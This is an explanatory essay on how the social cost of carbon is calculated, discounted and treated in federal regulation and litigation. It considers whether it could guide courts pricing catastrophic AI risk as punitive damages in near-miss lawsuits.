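# The social cost of carbon as a model for pricing AI catastrophe in damages awards

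## What the social cost of carbon measures, and the AI damages question put to it

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm caused by releasing one more metric ton of carbon dioxide into the atmosphere in a given year. It usually covers harm anywhere in the world and at any later date, discounted to a single value in the year of release. Economists have published such estimates since the early 1990s. American federal agencies began using them regularly after an appeals court ruled in November 2007 that a fuel economy regulation could not leave out the value of carbon. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024), counted more than 100 federal regulatory analyses that had used one since 2008. Canada, Germany and some American states also use such estimates.

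The harm from carbon emissions is hard to price because it falls on the whole world over several centuries, experts disagree widely about its size, and some of it may be catastrophic. Agencies and courts have still had to decide how much legal weight to give an estimate of it. A proposal for lawsuits over artificial intelligence would put courts in a similar position. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been a disaster, the court would add the expected cost of the disaster to the award. Someone would then have to put a figure on the disaster, and governments have tried harder to produce such a figure for carbon than for any other harm.

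### From a ton to a dollar figure

Suppose a power station emits one extra ton of carbon dioxide in 2030. The modeller first projects population, income and emissions far into the future without that ton. A climate model converts the emissions into temperatures and sea levels. A damage function, which gives the loss at each level of warming, then converts the temperatures into monetary losses from failed crops, heat deaths, flooded property and higher cooling bills. The modeller runs the calculation again with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide in 2030 and subtracts the first set of losses from the second. Dividing the difference by the number of tons in the pulse gives the marginal harm, which is the extra harm from one more unit of an activity. Finally, the modeller discounts each later year's loss and adds up the results.

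Economists call a computer model that links these steps an integrated assessment model. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), which reviewed the federal government's method at the government's request, divides the work into four modules (socioeconomic projections, climate, damages, and discounting) so that specialists in each field can check their own part.

With a constant discount rate, the calculation comes down to one line:

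SCC = Σ E[ΔDₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …, T

Here t is the number of years since the emission and T is the last year in the model. ΔDₜ is the extra loss per ton in year t, meaning the loss with the pulse minus the loss without it. E[ ] is the expected value, the average over all the outcomes the modeller considers possible, weighted by their probability. The letter r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce a future loss to find its value in the year of the emission, and Σ means the sum over the years. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) uses a more elaborate version, in which the discount rate varies with economic growth, and carries the sum to the year 2300.

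The E means that the social cost of carbon is an average over possible outcomes, so a rare disaster can raise it a great deal. In an invented example, a modeller makes 100 runs, each with different draws for the uncertain inputs. The discounted harm from a ton is $20 in 99 of them and $5,000 in the last. The typical result is $20, but the expected value is about $70, because the one bad run contributes more than all the others together. Real estimates have a somewhat similar shape, and EPA describes its results as distributions with long right tails. A social cost of carbon therefore prices the risk from a ton rather than forecasting the harm it will do, and how much catastrophic risk it includes depends on which outcomes the modeller allowed in the runs.

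Estimates of the social cost of carbon are incomplete. The measure is meant to include every effect of climate change, good or bad, but EPA concedes that leaving a kind of damage out of the model amounts to valuing it at zero. The 2023 estimates omit most of the consequences of changing rainfall as well as abrupt losses from passing a critical threshold in a natural system. EPA concluded that its figures were probably too low, but a working group at the Department of Energy argued in 2025 that the social cost of carbon was too high.

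### What discounting does

*Discounting 101* (Prest 2020) gives the formula for converting a single future sum to its present value as PV = FV / (1 + r)ᵗ, where PV is the present value, FV the future value, r the discount rate and t the number of years. In a savings account, $13.80 deposited now at 2 percent interest grows to about $100 in a century, so a $100 loss a century from now is worth about $13.80 today at that rate.

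At 3 percent the same loss is worth $5.20, and at 7 percent it is worth 12 cents. Both figures appear in Reason's *The Social Cost of Carbon Calculation Debate*, which describes congressional testimony that faulted the government for leaving out the 7 percent rate its own budget guidance called for. Raising the rate from 2 percent to 7 percent reduces the value of the loss by a factor of more than a hundred, with no change in the climate assumptions. The rate has such a large effect because the loss is so far in the future. If the $100 loss came in ten years instead, it would be worth about $82 at 2 percent and $51 at 7 percent, so the choice of rate would matter much less.

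Actual federal estimates also vary with the discount rate, though less sharply, since some of the harm from a ton comes early. Any single figure for the social cost of carbon therefore reflects a choice of rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Costs of Carbon/Greenhouse Gases* (2017) reproduces the government's August 2016 figures for a ton emitted in 2015: $11 at a 5 percent discount rate, $36 at 3 percent and $56 at 2.5 percent.

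### The federal values in order

The government has changed its central figure several times, and people quote the figures without their units. The first three in the table came from an interagency working group that the Obama administration set up in 2009, and EPA produced the fourth on its own. Most of the dates come from the timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* (2026).

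| Date | Central value per metric ton | Year of emission | Dollars of | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | $21 | 2010 | 2007 | 3% |
| August 2016 | $36 | 2015 | 2007 | 3% |
| February 2021 | $51 | 2020 | 2020 | 3% |
| November 2023 | $190 | 2020 | 2020 | 2% (near-term) |
| January 2025 | withdrawn | – | – | – |

The steady rise in the second column only partly reflects an increase in estimated harm. The 2016 table already put a ton emitted in 2020 at $42 in 2007 dollars. In 2021 the working group adjusted that figure for inflation, without adding new climate science, and got $51. The estimate then rose from $51 to $190 because EPA replaced the models and lowered the discount rate together. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives a general warning that estimates from different dates are hard to compare because their methods,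 scope and discount rates differ.

The table also leaves out the period from March 2017, when the first Trump administration disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents, to 2021. During that time agencies mostly used domestic-only values, which count only harm inside the United States. These values also used higher discount rates and were about seven times lower than the Obama figures, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The second withdrawal came in January 2025, and by May the White House had directed agencies to stop counting economic damage from climate change in regulations and permits, except where a statute requires it.

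### Three legal settings

In law, these values have so far been used mostly in regulation. A 1993 executive order requires an agency proposing a major rule to weigh the rule's costs against its benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation over the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2022) describes how agencies include carbon by multiplying the tons at stake by the value per ton. EPA's 2023 figures put a ton emitted in 2030 at $230, so a rule that avoids a million tons that year has a benefit of $230 million, or about $204 million discounted to 2024 at 2 percent.

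The agency chooses the number. A company, state or environmental group that dislikes it can sue once the agency has relied on it in a concrete decision, but the judge does not choose a replacement. Courts apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, a deferential test of whether the agency explained its decision reasonably. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 formulation, an agency fails the test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to a difference of view or to expertise. The challenger must show that the agency failed, and judges defer most readily on technical questions like this one. If the challenge succeeds, the court usually sends the matter back to the agency.

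A contested-case hearing is much closer to a trial. State utility commissions hold these hearings, and Minnesota's held one on the cost of carbon in the mid-2010s. An administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch, hears expert witnesses under oath and lets the parties cross-examine them. The judge then recommends a value, and the commission makes the final choice. Whoever proposes a value ordinarily has to show that it is more likely than not to be sound, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A federal estimate has no automatic authority, so its supporters have to defend it against rival experts. Deference applies later, when an appeals court reviews whether the record supports the commission's decision.

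In a damages case, a jury, or a judge if there is no jury, decides what one defendant must pay. The plaintiff must prove the harm, the defendant's responsibility for it, and a basis for the amount. An official estimate is at most evidence, which an expert witness normally presents and jurors may disbelieve. Appeals courts give juries some leeway on the amount of compensation but review punitive damages more closely. Many states also require stronger proof of misconduct for punitive damages.

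A win in the first setting therefore helps less in the third than it may seem to. When a court upholds an agency's carbon value, it holds that reasonable officials could have chosen that value, which could still be far wrong. A plaintiff who brought the same value to a jury would have to persuade the jurors that it was right, or at least accurate enough to justify awarding damages.

### Why anyone would want a catastrophe price in an AI case

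Compensatory damages are money awarded to make good the harm the plaintiff suffered, and punitive damages are awarded on top of that to punish the defendant or deter others. Courts already routinely discount compensatory damages for future losses to their present value. In an example from *Discounting to Present Value*, an online explanation of damages, a plaintiff who will face a $100 medical bill in a year receives $95.24 now, at an interest rate of 5 percent. The AI proposal is new because it would have courts price a loss that has not happened, probably never will, and would fall mainly on people who are not in the courtroom.

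The case for doing it anyway is about incentives. Suppose a developer releases an AI system without adequate safeguards, and the system disables a hospital's computers at a cost of $2 million. Suppose the same carelessness also carried a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, fifty times the harm the hospital can sue for. Such a disaster would be an uninsurable catastrophe, meaning one that no defendant or insurer could pay for. In the worst versions, no court would be left to order payment. A developer that looks only at its likely legal bills therefore has reason to prevent the hospital's loss but hardly any to prevent the disaster. The hospital's suit is a near-miss case, a lawsuit over limited harm from conduct that could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, and it may be the only occasion on which a court can charge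 for the larger risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil has developed the proposal that courts add the disaster's $100 million expected cost to the award as punitive damages.

Both figures behind the $100 million are made up, but a real plaintiff would need a probability and a loss that could withstand challenge by an opposing expert. The social cost of carbon is a natural place to look for help, because it is also an official price on a disputed and possibly ruinous harm. It is a precedent only in the sense of a practical model, since no ruling about carbon in a regulation binds a court setting damages against an AI company.

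The analogy also has limits. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so one estimate of the damage per ton applies to every emitter. Careless conduct with AI has no such unit, so a court would have to estimate how much the defendant's act added to the risk of catastrophe. Climate modellers can also test parts of their estimates against temperature records and a large literature on heat, harvests and deaths, whereas there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the next. An AI plaintiff is therefore more likely to be able to borrow a method for calculating and defending a figure than the figure itself.

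## The 2007 fuel economy ruling: when a court refuses a value of zero

The ruling that brought carbon values into regular federal use concerned fuel economy standards for pickup trucks, minivans and sport utility vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the standards for these "light trucks" in April 2006, covering model years 2008 to 2011. Each manufacturer's fleet had to average 22.5 miles per gallon in 2008 and 23.5 in 2010, and from 2011 the target would depend on vehicle size. Eleven states, two cities and four public interest groups challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court ruled in November 2007 and issued a replacement opinion in August 2008. The changes affected only a separate dispute about environmental studies, so *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008) contains the same reasoning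 on carbon as the 2007 opinion.

### A standard that depended on the sum

A 1975 energy statute required NHTSA to set standards at the "maximum feasible" level after considering four factors, including the country's need to conserve energy. NHTSA turned this into a cost-benefit calculation. It started from the fuel economy each manufacturer already planned to reach and added fuel-saving technology, cheapest first, until the next improvement would cost as much as its benefits were worth. Leaving out a benefit therefore made the agency stop adding technology too early.

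Suppose the next improvement costs $2.10 for every gallon it saves, and the agency counts only $2.00 of benefits per gallon, so it rejects the improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which commented on the rule, put the carbon benefit at about 15 cents a gallon. Including that benefit raises the total to about $2.15, and the agency would accept the improvement.

NHTSA put dollar values on several other uncertain effects, including crashes, noise, congestion, common air pollutants and energy security, and it analysed how stricter standards would affect jobs and vehicle sales. It gave carbon dioxide no value, saying that published estimates of the damage varied too widely, as did estimates of the cost of avoiding emissions or of capturing and storing them.

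Commenters had sent the agency these figures, which the court described in its opinion:

| Proposed by | Dollars per ton of carbon dioxide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Resources Defense Council | $8 to $26.50 | Values used by California's utility regulator, an Idaho power company and the European permit market |
| National Commission on Energy Policy, cited by the same group | $3 to $19 | Estimated benefits of measures to cut emissions |
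| Environmental Defense and the Union of Concerned Scientists | at least $13.60 | Average damage in 28 peer-reviewed studies |
| Environmental Defense, in a later letter | $26 to $47 | A study sponsored by the British government |

Some of the original figures were in dollars per ton of carbon, not per ton of carbon dioxide. A ton of carbon produces about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so the $13.60 in the third row equals $50 per ton of carbon. NHTSA mixed up the two units when it described that recommendation. A National Academy of Sciences committee, whose report the agency relied on for other parts of the rule, had also chosen $50 per ton of carbon.

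### Why the court rejected the omission

The court accepted a range of estimates but held that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". NHTSA's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon, or a little under $1 per ton of carbon dioxide. The lawyer argued that the agency had assigned no value rather than a value of zero, but the judges wrote that they failed to see the difference. They were right, because in a calculation that stops when costs catch up with benefits, omitting a benefit produces the same standard as valuing it at $0.

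The width of the range didn't help the agency. When estimates run from $1 to $47, an analyst can report the uncertainty by calculating the standard at several values and showing how much it changes, or by choosing one value and defending it. Leaving carbon out amounts to choosing $0, which is outside the range and which none of the studies before the agency recommended.

The court had other reasons. NHTSA had priced other benefits that were also hard to value. A reviewer from Argonne National Laboratory had warned the agency that a wide range of dollar values was no reason to exclude carbon, since the values for ordinary air pollutants also ranged widely. The agency had never explained why it considered the range "extremely wide" when several commenters and the Academy committee had settled on the same $50, or why the cost of capturing and storing carbon mattered to a rule about cars.

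The omission was also large enough to affect the result. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that a $50 carbon value would raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. The whole rule raised the standard by about 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011. The court used a range of 10 to 22 cents a gallon, which would make the carbon benefit of the 2.8 billion gallons saved by the 2011 trucks roughly $280 million to $616 million before discounting. NHTSA had estimated the net benefits of the 2011 standard at $461 million.

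The weakest part of this reasoning is the use of a permit price as evidence of damage. A permit price, like the European one in the table, mostly reflects what it costs companies to cut emissions, and the court had just agreed with the challengers that the cost of avoiding emissions was not what the agency needed to know. The 28 damage studies were better evidence, and the court could have reached the same result on those alone.

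The judges sent the rule back and told NHTSA to include a monetary value for carbon, but left the agency free to choose any figure it could defend. A later interagency group produced the first government-wide estimate.

### How far "not zero" goes

The argument that a harm's expected cost is above zero proves very little by itself, because almost any harm that someone can describe has some chance of happening, and no agency could price them all. The challengers in the fuel economy case also had peer-reviewed estimates, recommendations clustered around one figure, and a calculation showing that the figure would change the standard.

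The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction when it explained why one of its earlier cases did not apply. In *Citizens for Clean Air v. EPA* (1992), opponents of a waste incinerator in Spokane argued that EPA should have considered recycling as a way to reduce the plant's pollution. They had no hard evidence that recycling would reduce pollution further once the plant had modern filters, and the statute required them to meet a high threshold. The court allowed EPA to leave recycling out. A catastrophe estimate with no evidence for its lower end would resemble the recycling claim more than the carbon values.

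The ruling also depended on NHTSA's choice to use cost-benefit analysis. The court held that the 1975 statute neither required nor prohibited setting standards this way, but that once NHTSA did so, it could not "put a thumb on the scale" by undervaluing benefits and overvaluing costs. The opinion left open what the law would require of an agency that never totaled costs and benefits in dollars.

### Coal mines: benefits in dollars, climate harm in words

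That question came up repeatedly under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. The statute governs the quality of the study, so an agency that has studied the harm carefully and disclosed it may still approve the project. The agency can usually describe the harm without putting a dollar value on it.

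Two district courts nevertheless faulted agencies for putting a dollar value on a project's benefits but not on its climate harm. In *High Country Conservation Advocates v. United States Forest Service* (2014), a federal judge in Colorado reviewed a decision that opened the way to more coal mining on public land. The draft study had used the social cost of carbon to quantify the climate harm, but the final study dropped that figure and kept dollar estimates of the economic benefits. The judge held that quantifying only the benefits without explaining why was arbitrary. Columbia Law School's *Judge Endorses Use of the Social Cost of Carbon in NEPA Analysis* presents the decision as an endorsement of the metric, but the judge faulted the unexplained difference in treatment.

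The Montana case, *Montana Environmental Information Center v. U.S. Office of Surface Mining* (2017), concerned an expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine that would add 176 million tons of coal to the mine's permitted reserves. The Interior Department had estimated the project's economic benefits in dollars but declined to do the same for its emissions. The district court held that a tool for pricing the emissions was available and that the department had inflated the benefits while playing down the harm. It set aside the department's study and barred mining of federal coal in the expansion area until the department complied. Both judges used the consistency reasoning of the fuel economy case, although the statute before them did not require a cost-benefit analysis.

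### Gas terminals: no number required

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, reached a different result in 2016. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had approved a plan to export liquefied natural gas from Cove Point in Maryland, and environmental groups said it should have used the social cost of carbon to assess emissions from building and running the facility. FERC declined, arguing that experts did not agree on a discount rate, so the results varied widely; that the tool did not measure a project's physical effects on the environment; and that no one had established how many dollars of harm counted as "significant", the question an environmental review has to answer.

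In *EarthReports, Inc. v. FERC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit upheld FERC's refusal to use the social cost of carbon tool. The challengers had suggested that FERC show results for the full range of discount rates or disclose the tool's limitations. The court held this against them because it read the suggestion as conceding that the tool was imprecise. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, had treated a range of values as proof that an agency could price carbon.

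The two results are easier to reconcile given how each agency used its numbers. NHTSA set its standard by adding up costs and benefits, so leaving out carbon changed the total. The D.C. Circuit's discussion of the social cost of carbon mentions no dollar estimate of Cove Point's benefits that would have made leaving out the cost of its emissions one-sided. FERC's third reason also has some force in that setting, since an official cannot judge whether an effect of, say, $40 million is significant without a threshold to compare it with.

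FERC approved two gas terminals near Brownsville, Texas, in 2019 and again gave those three reasons for not using the social cost of carbon, but this time it lost in court. The challengers had cited a regulation requiring agencies that could not obtain information about a foreseeable and significant harm to evaluate it by methods "generally accepted in the scientific community", and FERC never responded to the argument. In *Vecinos para el Bienestar de la Comunidad Costera v. FERC* (August 2021), the D.C. Circuit sent the approvals back without cancelling them and ordered FERC to explain whether the regulation called for the social cost of carbon or some other method. The court said FERC could have used a range of discount rates and set its own threshold for significance, but it expressly did not require either.

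So the challengers won an explanation. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Social Cost of Carbon and Environmental Justice Analysis on Remand* (2023) reports that FERC then considered the metric for the larger project and reaffirmed its approval of the terminal and the pipeline, with one commissioner dissenting.

### The Montana mine again

After losing in court in 2017, the Interior Department wrote a new study of the Bull Mountains mine and again declined to use the social cost of carbon. It argued that the government had designed the metric for regulations, that the Trump administration had since withdrawn the supporting documents, and that the environmental statute did not require cost-benefit analysis. It also said that it had not fully quantified the social benefits of coal power, so a dollar figure for the harm alone would be misleading. The metric gave a cost of $4.2 billion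 to $22.1 billion, depending on the discount rate and the dollar value used, and the department considered that range too wide to be useful.

In *350 Montana v. Haaland* (2022), the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded that the Interior Department had to use the social cost of carbon, but it still ruled against the department's study of a coal mine. The department had called the mine's emissions "minor" after comparing them with the world's emissions, and the court pointed out that almost any single source would look minor by that comparison. The coal was expected to produce more greenhouse gas in each year of operation than the largest single source in the United States. The majority found no scientific standard behind the word "minor", although it said it was unclear whether the department had any other metric available. Judge Ryan Nelson dissented, arguing that the finding deserved deference.

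A narrower form of the consistency argument survived this decision. In September 2022 the Montana district court considered another coal mine expansion whose economic benefits the government had priced. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court held that the government also had to quantify the socioeconomic cost of the emissions. But, citing *350 Montana*, it rejected a magistrate judge's conclusion that the government had to use the social cost of carbon to do so.

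### Seven County narrows the reviews

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made environmental reviews much harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The D.C. Circuit had ruled that the government's study did not adequately examine the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had sat on the *EarthReports* panel, wrote for the majority that courts must give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of these studies. He added that an agency need not examine the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review.

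Much of the carbon in the earlier cases was emitted away from the project under review. Burning the coal accounted for 97 percent of the projected emissions in *350 Montana*, and an agency could now argue that the power stations burning it are separate projects. Excluding those emissions would leave far fewer tons to price, whatever the value per ton. *Vecinos* has also lost its regulatory basis, because the White House environmental council rescinded its review regulations in 2025, including the one FERC had failed to discuss.

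*Seven County* does not overrule the holding on carbon in the fuel economy case. That holding rested on the 1975 energy statute and the general requirement that agencies explain their decisions, while the newer decision interprets a different law.

### The duty, and why it stops at agencies

The cases support a fairly narrow rule. If a federal agency justifies a decision by adding up its effects in dollars, it may not leave out climate harm that good evidence shows has a value above zero, unless it gives a sound reason for treating that harm differently from the uncertain effects it did price. Agencies have no general duty to price carbon, and even one that must quantify the harm may be free to use another method. Of these decisions, the fuel economy ruling is the only one in which an appeals court applied the rule. The coal decisions that applied it came from district courts, whose decisions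 do not bind other judges.

An agency can also satisfy the rule by removing the dollar value of a mine's benefits from its study, so that it no longer prices only one side. The Interior Department made a related argument when it said it had not fully quantified the benefits of coal power. Some officials would probably respond to a consistency duty this way, so the duty may not force catastrophe estimates into their decisions.

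The duty does not carry over to a jury. It comes from a statute on the review of agency action and works by making officials give reasons that a judge can test, whereas jurors usually announce a verdict and a sum without reasons. More importantly, a jury awarding compensation decides what the defendant owes this plaintiff, not the total social cost of the defendant's conduct, so harm to strangers is outside the question.

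The burden of proof also differs. Once the challengers in the fuel economy case had discredited NHTSA's explanation, NHTSA had to find a defensible number. In a damages case, the plaintiff has to find one, even after showing that the loss is "certainly not zero". A plaintiff who fails ordinarily gets nothing, and a judge has no reason to call that result arbitrary.

American damages law has a doctrine that resembles the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co.* (1931), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who has proved that the defendant caused damage may recover even when the amount is uncertain, as long as the evidence supports a reasonable estimate. The wrongdoer bears some of the risk of imprecision. But the plaintiff in that case had already lost business. In a near-miss case over AI, the hospital can prove that its computers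 failed, and *Story Parchment* may help it if the cost of that failure is hard to calculate, but the doctrine doesn't compensate it for a wider disaster that never occurred.

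## The 2010 federal estimate and the dispute over its catastrophic tail

The Ninth Circuit had left NHTSA free to choose its own carbon value, and for a few years federal agencies all used different ones. The final fuel economy standards for 2011 valued a ton of carbon dioxide at $2 counting only harm inside the United States, and at $33 counting harm worldwide. The Transportation Department had used $7 in a 2008 proposal. An Energy Department rule that year used a range of $0 to $20, and EPA published preliminary worldwide figures of $40 and $68. In 2009 two White House offices convened six agencies to agree on common values. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon explained the results in its *Technical Support Document* (2010).

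The 2010 values had to account for the chance of a climate catastrophe, but economists were then arguing about whether anyone could calculate the expected cost of one. The dispute matters for the AI proposal because almost all of the damages in a near-miss case would come from the expected cost of a catastrophe.

### How the group built its values

The group used three integrated assessment models that economists had developed around 1990, and did no research of its own on climate damage. The models were DICE, by William Nordhaus of Yale; PAGE, by Chris Hope; and FUND, by Richard Tol. The group ran all three with the same assumptions about future growth and emissions, the climate's response to carbon dioxide, and the discount rate. It left everything else, including the damage functions, as the modellers had set it.

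The group took five projections of growth and emissions from an exercise run by Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum. In four, governments do little or nothing new about climate change, and carbon dioxide reaches between 612 and 889 parts per million by 2100. The fifth assumes the world stabilises greenhouse gases at a much lower level. The projections stopped in 2100, so the group extended them to 2300. It considered giving each projection a probability but found too little information to do so rigorously, so it weighted all five equally.

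The climate's response came in as a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had put it at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C, and had said that much higher values could not be ruled out. The group compared four distributions that fitted this statement and chose one by the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, which follows from a simple formula:

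S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

S is the climate sensitivity in degrees, 1.2 is the warming with no feedbacks, and g is the strength of feedbacks such as the loss of reflective ice. As g rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9, S goes from 2.4 to 3, 4, 6 and 12. Symmetrical uncertainty about g therefore gives S a long upper tail. Under this distribution, the sensitivity had a 5 percent chance of exceeding about 7.1°C, while the equivalent threshold for the three alternatives was 5.2°C to 6.0°C. The group had chosen the distribution with the most weight on extreme warming, but it set the probability of any sensitivity above 10°C to zero.

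The group ran each of the 45 combinations of three models, five projections and three discount rates (2.5, 3 and 5 percent) 10,000 times with different random draws. In DICE only the climate sensitivity varied, while in PAGE and FUND many other assumptions varied too. The group then pooled the results at each discount rate, weighting every model and projection equally, which gave 150,000 estimates per rate. It took the average at each rate as an official value and added a fourth, the 95th percentile at 3 percent.

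| Year of emission | Average at 5% | Average at 3% | Average at 2.5% | 95th percentile at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $4.70 | $21.40 | $35.10 | $64.90 |
| 2020 | $6.80 | $26.30 | $41.70 | $80.70 |
| 2050 | $15.70 | $44.90 | $65.00 | $136.20 |

All of these are in 2007 dollars per metric ton. For a ton emitted in 2010, the group rounded them to $5, $21, $35 and $65. It called $21 the central value but urged agencies to consider the full range.

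The central value depends heavily on the equal weighting of the three models. At 3 percent, DICE averaged $28.30 and PAGE $29.80, but FUND averaged only $6.00. Without FUND, the central value would have been about $29. At 5 percent, FUND's average was below zero, meaning that an extra ton did slightly more good than harm, partly because carbon dioxide helps crops grow and some cold regions gain from warming. The group weighted the models equally to avoid choosing between them, and gave no evidence that they were equally likely to be right.

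### Catastrophe in the three models

DICE adds a small allowance for catastrophe to the damage at each level of warming. Nordhaus based the allowance on an expert survey he published in 1994 and assumed a 4 percent chance of catastrophe at 2.5°C. Every run of DICE includes the same average allowance, so no single run contains an actual catastrophe.

In PAGE, a disaster, which Hope calls a discontinuity, either happens or doesn't. Once warming passes a threshold, the chance of a discontinuity rises with temperature. The threshold, the rate of increase and the size of the loss all vary from run to run. The chance is close to zero at 2.5°C, so PAGE estimates less catastrophic harm than DICE from moderate warming, but the losses in its bad runs are much larger. At the 95th percentile with a 3 percent discount rate, the estimate was $113 a ton in PAGE and $58 in DICE.

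FUND does not model catastrophe. Tol had listed extreme climate scenarios among the "big unknowns" that his model omitted. High draws for climate sensitivity still raise FUND's estimates of ordinary damages, such as those from heat and sea level rise.

The most extreme estimate nevertheless seems to have come from FUND. Across all the runs, estimates for a ton emitted in 2010 ranged from −$5,192 to $66,116. The group did not say which model produced the top figure, but only FUND at a 2.5 percent discount rate had a reported variance large enough to allow it. If FUND did produce it, that one draw out of 50,000 accounted for about a tenth of the model's $13.60 average at that rate, even though FUND does not include a catastrophe.

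The group acknowledged gaps in the models. None of them put a value on ocean acidification, and the group called the loss of species exceedingly difficult to price. The models covered few of the ways damage in one region or industry spreads to others, such as through migration or conflict over water. They also assumed that people can always make up for damage to nature by consuming more of something else. The group cited a 2009 survey of experts that implied at least a 16 to 36 percent chance of crossing a major climate tipping point with warming of roughly 2°C to 4°C by 2100. It added that crossing one need not cause an economic catastrophe, so the survey could not be used directly in the models. Newer models have tried to include some tipping points.

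### The 95th percentile as an allowance for disaster

The group added the fourth value mainly because of risk aversion. Many people would pay more to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million than to avoid a certain loss of $1,000, although the expected cost is the same. The three averages do not reflect this preference, in line with White House guidance that analysts should normally treat equal expected costs as equal. The 95th percentile value, $65 for a 2010 ton, gave agencies a figure for worse-than-expected outcomes without requiring the group to decide how risk-averse the government should be.

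The fourth value is an odd measure of catastrophic risk because it marks where the worst 5 percent of outcomes begins, regardless of how bad they get. Of the 150,000 estimates at a 3 percent discount rate, 7,500 were above $65. If each of those had been ten times higher, the 95th percentile would still have been $65, but the average would have risen sharply. The fourth value also depends on which disasters the modellers included.

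The group updated its values in May 2013 by running newer versions of the same three models. It revised them several more times, ending with the *Technical Support Document* (2016), which it issued under a broader name, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases. The updates kept the four-value format. In one edition of the update, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon put the cost of a ton emitted in 2050 at $26, $71, $97 and $220, so the central and 95th percentile values had both risen by around 60 percent. Nordhaus also reported a substantial increase when he revised DICE again in 2017. A federal appeals court upheld an agency's use of the group's numbers in 2016.

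### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A year before the group published its values, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that calculations of this kind could miss the most important part of the problem. A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. Weitzman claimed that uncertainty about the climate inherently tends to produce fat tails, and that the expected cost may then have no limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

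His model has two periods, now and about two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and C is future consumption after subtracting all climate damage. He asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future:

price = β × E[C^(−η)]

β is a discount for time. The exponent η measures how quickly an extra dollar gains value as people become poorer. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Strictly speaking, the theorem is about this price rather than a dollar loss, but Weitzman uses it as a stand-in for the cost of future uncertainty and reports that other measures behave in a similar way.

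If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, the price is finite, because the probability of a disaster falls much faster than its harm grows. Economists often make this assumption about consumption.

Weitzman then drops the assumption that anyone knows the width of the bell curve. People have to estimate it from their prior beliefs and a limited number of observations, such as past climate studies, so they must allow for the true curve being wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails. The chance of a fall of size y in the logarithm of consumption now shrinks only like 1/yᵐ, where m grows with the amount of evidence, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(ηy). However large m is, the exponential growth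 eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so the price is infinite.

In an invented example with η = 2 and m = 4, ignoring constants, the chance times the value is about 35 at y = 5, when consumption is 0.7 percent of today's. At y = 10 it is about 48,500 and still climbing. With a standard bell curve, the figures are 0.08 and practically zero. More evidence makes m larger, so the climb starts at a higher y, but no finite amount of evidence prevents it, because the data contain few or no extreme events.

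By y = 10, consumption is less than one ten-thousandth of today's, too little for anyone to survive. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which society is effectively dead, and derives it from λ, the amount society would pay to avoid its own end. For individuals, studies of what people pay for safety suggest a λ of around 100 times yearly consumption, so a person would give up about 1 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death. The figure for civilisation is presumably higher, but nobody knows by how much. In the theorem's final form, the price grows without limit as λ does.

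A floor makes every answer finite, but the answer depends on where the floor is set. Weitzman calculates that with λ at 1,000 and η at 2, a society facing a one in 200 chance of a life-ending catastrophe would pay about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid it. For the same probability, the same formulas give about 33 percent if λ is 100 and 98 percent if it is 10,000. Someone who wanted a moderate answer could get one by choosing a moderate λ, and there would be no data to contradict the choice.

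Weitzman averaged 22 published studies of climate sensitivity and added a rough allowance for methane and carbon dioxide escaping from thawing soils. He estimated that a doubling of greenhouse gases had a 5 percent chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming, and a 1 percent chance of causing more than 20°C. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The interagency group's distribution stopped at 10°C and left out the long-term feedbacks, so its runs could not include the outcomes that worried him most.

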